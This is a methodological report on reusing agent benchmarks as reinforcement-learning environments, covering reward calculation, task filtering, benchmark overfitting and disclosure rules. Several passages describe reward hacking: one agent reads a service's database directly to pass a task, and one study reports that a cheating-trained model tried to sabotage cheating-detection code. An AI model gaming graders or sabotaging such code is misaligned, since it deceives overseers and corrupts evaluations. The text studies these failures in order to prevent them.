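Cost limits how much evaluators can review. The UK AI Security Institute paid about £30 to search 90 long trajectories for one behaviour. At that rate, searching all 6,390 trajectories would cost about £2,100 per behaviour. *Transect* (2026) makes very long logs easier to navigate by linking a summary of the agent's activities to the original messages, but many of its labels still come from model reviewers.

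Outsiders can't do this analysis if the logs are private. CAISI had allowed internet access when it ran SWE-bench Verified, and it learned from other evaluators' published trajectories that they had not. Developers often withhold logs to protect trade secrets, personal data or unpublished tasks. Kirgis and colleagues recommend removing sensitive details and giving independent evaluators controlled access, and CAISI suggests publishing the logs for a representative subset of tasks. Publishing only a subset protects the remaining tasks, but the developer shouldn't choose the subset after seeing the results.

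## Using the same environments for testing and training

Developers can also use evaluation logs as training data and evaluation tasks as training tasks. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the actions in its better attempts more likely. This requires a way to reset the environment, a sandbox, and an automatic grader, since grading thousands of attempts by hand is impractical. An agent evaluation already has all three, and its score becomes the reward.

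### How a score becomes a reward

Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* gives the calculation for two coding models. The model makes several attempts at each task, and attempt i gets an "advantage":

```
Aᵢ = rᵢ − bᵢ
```

rᵢ is the attempt's reward, and bᵢ is the average reward of the other attempts, weighted by how many tokens the model wrote in each. Training makes the model's tokens in attempt i more likely if Aᵢ is positive and less likely if it is negative.

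Suppose a model attempts the expense task eight times, writes the same amount each time and succeeds twice. Each success has an advantage of 1 − 1/7 = 0.86, and each failure has an advantage of 0 − 2/7 = −0.29. If all eight attempts get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

The training reward can differ slightly from the benchmark score. Poolside's graders give 1 or 0, but an attempt gets −0.1 if it contains a malformed tool call or the agent quits after too few steps.

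Developers also use supervised fine-tuning, in which they collect successful trajectories, often from a stronger model, and train their own model to imitate them.

### What training needs from a task

| | Testing | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | often a few hundred tasks | often tens of thousands |
| Speed | a trial can take hours | results from slow trials arrive after the model has changed |
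| Noise | random grading errors blur comparisons | random errors partly average out, but the model learns from consistent ones |
| Difficulty | unsolved tasks leave room for progress | unsolved tasks teach nothing |
| Secrecy | the model must not have trained on the task | the agent must not see the answers or the grader |

Poolside keeps several thousand containers running at once. Every two training steps, it updates the copies of the model that perform the trials, and it doesn't use trajectories more than ten steps old. It drops tasks that the starting model always or never solved and samples the rest in proportion to their failure rate. A task with a 20% success rate therefore comes up four times as often as one with an 80% success rate.

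Partial credit is more useful in training than in a headline score. *Open Pareto-frontier 35B Intelligence for Co-work* (Accio Team, 2026) describes Occamy-1.0, a small model for office work built from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The team found that all-or-nothing grading often gave strong and weak models the same result, while partial credit showed differences in how well they gathered evidence and used tools. The team also leaves out trials that failed because a sandbox or grader broke, since a reward of zero would teach the model to avoid actions that may have been correct.

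### Shared tools and suppliers

After Terminal-Bench's release, people began using it for reinforcement learning and for fine-tuning data, which Harbor's developers say surprised them. Harbor now supports both uses. The sample code in Harbor's *RL* runs a set of trials and passes each score and the model's tokens to the training software. If a trial has no grading result, this code sets the reward to 0, so developers who copy it should first add a rule for crashes like the Accio Team's.

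Harbor's export tool, described in *SFT*, turns trials into fine-tuning data. It can keep only the successful trials and upload them to Hugging Face. An evaluator who uses it on benchmark trials might therefore publish worked solutions to the test.

Prime Intellect, which sells computing and training services, describes training environments and agent evaluations as "basically the same thing", since both consist of a dataset, a harness and scoring rules. It offers an open-source library called verifiers and a catalogue called the Environments Hub. Its *Own Your Intelligence* advertises more than 2,500 environments. According to Hugging Face's *Exploring Environments Hub*, the catalogue includes Terminal-Bench alongside training games such as Wordle.

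Meta and Hugging Face launched OpenEnv, a shared interface for environments, in October 2025 (Hugging Face, *Building the Open Agent Ecosystem Together*, 2025). OpenEnv uses `reset()` and `step()` calls like Gym's and adds `state()`. It leaves the definition of rewards to other software. Hugging Face's *The Open Source Community is backing OpenEnv for Agentic RL* (2026) says that a committee including Nvidia, Prime Intellect and the environment supplier Fleet AI took over its coordination in June 2026. Hugging Face's *Harbor Integration for Training LLMs with Environments* describes a direct connection between Harbor and the training library TRL that lets developers change the task, scaffold or sandbox separately.

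Other companies build environments for sale. Bespoke Labs raised $40 million in July 2026 to build environments for training and testing agents (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*). Plato raised $16 million in October to build simulated jobs (Stanciuc, 2026, *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*). AI laboratories may spend far more. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year.

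### Gains that don't carry over

The Procgen experiments with video games showed that training an agent on tasks closely related to those in a test can raise its score more than it improves its general ability.

Occamy's last stage of training suggests a similar effect in office work, though the evidence is weak. In that stage, the Accio Team used only what they call the "Claw task pool":

| Benchmark | Before the last stage | After |
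|---|---|---|
| Claw-Eval | 79.2 | 82.2 |
| WildClawBench | 48.3 | 49.2 |
| AutomationBench | 29.0 | 27.6 |

The largest gain was on Claw-Eval, which is probably the closest to the training tasks, judging by its name. But all three changes are small enough that chance could explain them.

The finished model also scored slightly higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on Claw-Eval (82.2 to 81.8), but far lower on WildClawBench (49.2 to 67.2) and Terminal-Bench 2.1 (59.0 to 88.8). Claw-Eval alone would therefore give a misleading comparison of the two models. One possible reason is that training on similar tasks raised the finished model's Claw-Eval score. Another is that Claw-Eval may no longer distinguish between strong models, since the four larger models in the comparison all scored between 81.6 and 83.9.

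A developer can also overfit to a benchmark without training on its tasks, by using benchmark scores to choose between versions of a model. Poolside evaluates its models automatically during every training experiment and calls agentic evaluations "the primary signal we optimize against". It compared versions of its fine-tuning data on an adapted form of SWE-bench Verified, one of the four agent benchmarks it reports results on. If a developer tries 20 equally good versions and each score has a standard error of 2 points, the highest score will be about 3.7 points above the average by chance.

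### When training rewards an exploit

A flaw in a grader can let an agent pass a test it should fail, and in training it can also teach the model to cheat. If an attempt's advantage is its reward (1 for a pass, 0 for a failure) minus the average reward of the other attempts, and seven honest attempts fail while an eighth passes by exploiting the flaw, the exploit gets an advantage of 1 and each honest attempt gets −0.14. Training then makes the model more likely to use the exploit and less likely to attempt the task honestly.

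Filtering tasks by difficulty can make this worse. The Accio Team describe a task that requires a tool that doesn't work. No legitimate attempt can succeed, so a filter that drops unsolved tasks should remove it. But if the model succeeds in one of 16 attempts by reading the service's database directly, the task looks hard but solvable. The only impossible tasks that pass such a filter are the ones an agent can exploit. Sampling harder tasks more often, as Poolside does, would then give these tasks extra weight.

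The Accio Team now use the same protections for selecting tasks as for training. In their latest audit of 4,352 trajectories, they confirmed four cases of reward hacking, all on one task. They conclude that the main cause was faulty tasks and graders rather than strategic deception by the model. The true number of cases could be higher, because they counted a case only if they could link a specific action to manipulation of the evaluation.

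In a 2025 study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, Anthropic's researchers found that a model that learned to cheat in training also behaved worse in unrelated tests. They gave the model information about possible exploits, then trained it on real coding environments from Anthropic's own training that were known to be exploitable. For example, when later asked to work on code for detecting such cheating, the model tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Telling the model during training that the exploits were acceptable largely prevented these wider effects, although it still cheated. Because the researchers chose vulnerable environments and told the model about exploits, the study shows what this kind of training can cause, but not how often these effects occur in ordinary training.

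### Repairs that serve both uses

Many faults harm both testing and training. Poolside runs code for both on the same platform, so making the platform more reliable improves both. Poolside also repaired tasks in all four of its agent benchmarks. One Terminal-Bench 2.0 test required `main.py.c` to be the only file in its folder, so agents that compiled the program there failed. Poolside changed the test to check only that the file exists. It also stored local copies of packages that tasks had downloaded from unreliable sources, removed later commits from the images, and offered fixes to the benchmarks' maintainers.

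A developer that repairs the benchmarks it reports scores on has a conflict of interest, even if every repair is sensible. Poolside gave each Terminal-Bench task three hours, 32 processors and 48 GB of memory. It also changed a SWE-bench Multilingual test to accept an unusual result that its own sandbox produced. It compares its scores mostly with figures published by other developers, who may have used different settings. Poolside lists its changes, so readers can at least judge them.

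The Accio Team's checks on training tasks would also improve tests. A reference solution may use information that an agent cannot find. For example, if an agent can update an expense claim only through a web address that contains the claim's number, the team would check that the number appears somewhere the agent can look.

For tasks that change records, the team also compares the service's log with the scaffold's log of tool calls. A change without a matching call suggests that the agent bypassed the tools. This check can't detect an agent that only reads the database, so the sandbox still has to block direct access.

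### Practice or fitting the test

Practising realistic tasks is also a legitimate way to learn. If a model practises on thousands of simulated expense claims and can then file real ones, the training has worked. Hugging Face makes a similar case for training open models to use particular scaffolds. It says Claude Code and Codex keep improving partly because their developers train models to use them.

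This argument is convincing when the agent will work in the environment where it trained. A company with one expenses website doesn't need an agent that can use all the others. The argument is much weaker when a developer presents the score as evidence about a wider range of work.

An evaluator can separate the two by testing the model on tasks that differ more and more from its training. For a model that trained on one expenses website, the tests might be:

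| Test | What a large gain would suggest |
|---|---|
| New receipts on the same website | the model hasn't just memorised the answers |
| The same website with a changed layout, or an API | it doesn't depend on one interface |
| A different expenses website | it has learned to file claims |
| A held-out environment, such as a travel-booking system | it has learned skills that apply to other office work |

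The evaluator should run the same tests on the model as it was before training. If the score rises from 40% to 80% on the training website with new receipts, but only from 40% to 45% on a different website, the model has mostly learned to use the training website. Testing a model that received the same amount of training on unrelated tasks also helps, because any extra training might have produced the five-point gain.

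Published results show some transfer, but mostly to similar work. Occamy gained 20.1 points between its starting model and its final version on AutomationBench, which was not in the task pool for its last training stage. However, its fine-tuning data included other workflow-automation tasks. Occamy also gained 9.5 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with Terminus 2, a scaffold that is not among the three the Accio Team names in its account of the training. That would be better evidence of transfer to a new interface, but with one trial on each of 89 tasks, the gain could be due to chance.

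Poolside saw a similar pattern when it adjusted the mix of data for the earliest stage of training. In a small-scale experiment, scores rose by 5% to 54% on the benchmarks that guided the adjustment and by 16% to 39% on held-out ones. But the held-out benchmarks also tested skills such as coding, and scores on four tests of common sense fell by 0.9% to 6.8%.

### Rules for separation and disclosure

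1. Separate test and training tasks before training begins, and split them by source. Tasks from the same repository, application or template should all go on one side, because they share code, data and solutions.
2. Mark test tasks as unavailable for training, along with their starting data, grading files and logs. The Accio Team also keep this material away from anyone or anything that writes training tasks. Export tools should refuse to process marked trials.
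3. Search for near copies after building the environments. Two tasks with different names may turn out to have the same services and data.
4. Choose training data, settings and checkpoints with one held-out set, and keep another for the final score.
5. Repair graders before using their scores as rewards, and inspect the successful trials on any task that the model rarely solves.
6. Disclose any training environments that share software, templates or a supplier with the test, and say whether training used the same scaffold. If the developer changed the benchmark, it should publish scores on both the original and the repaired version.
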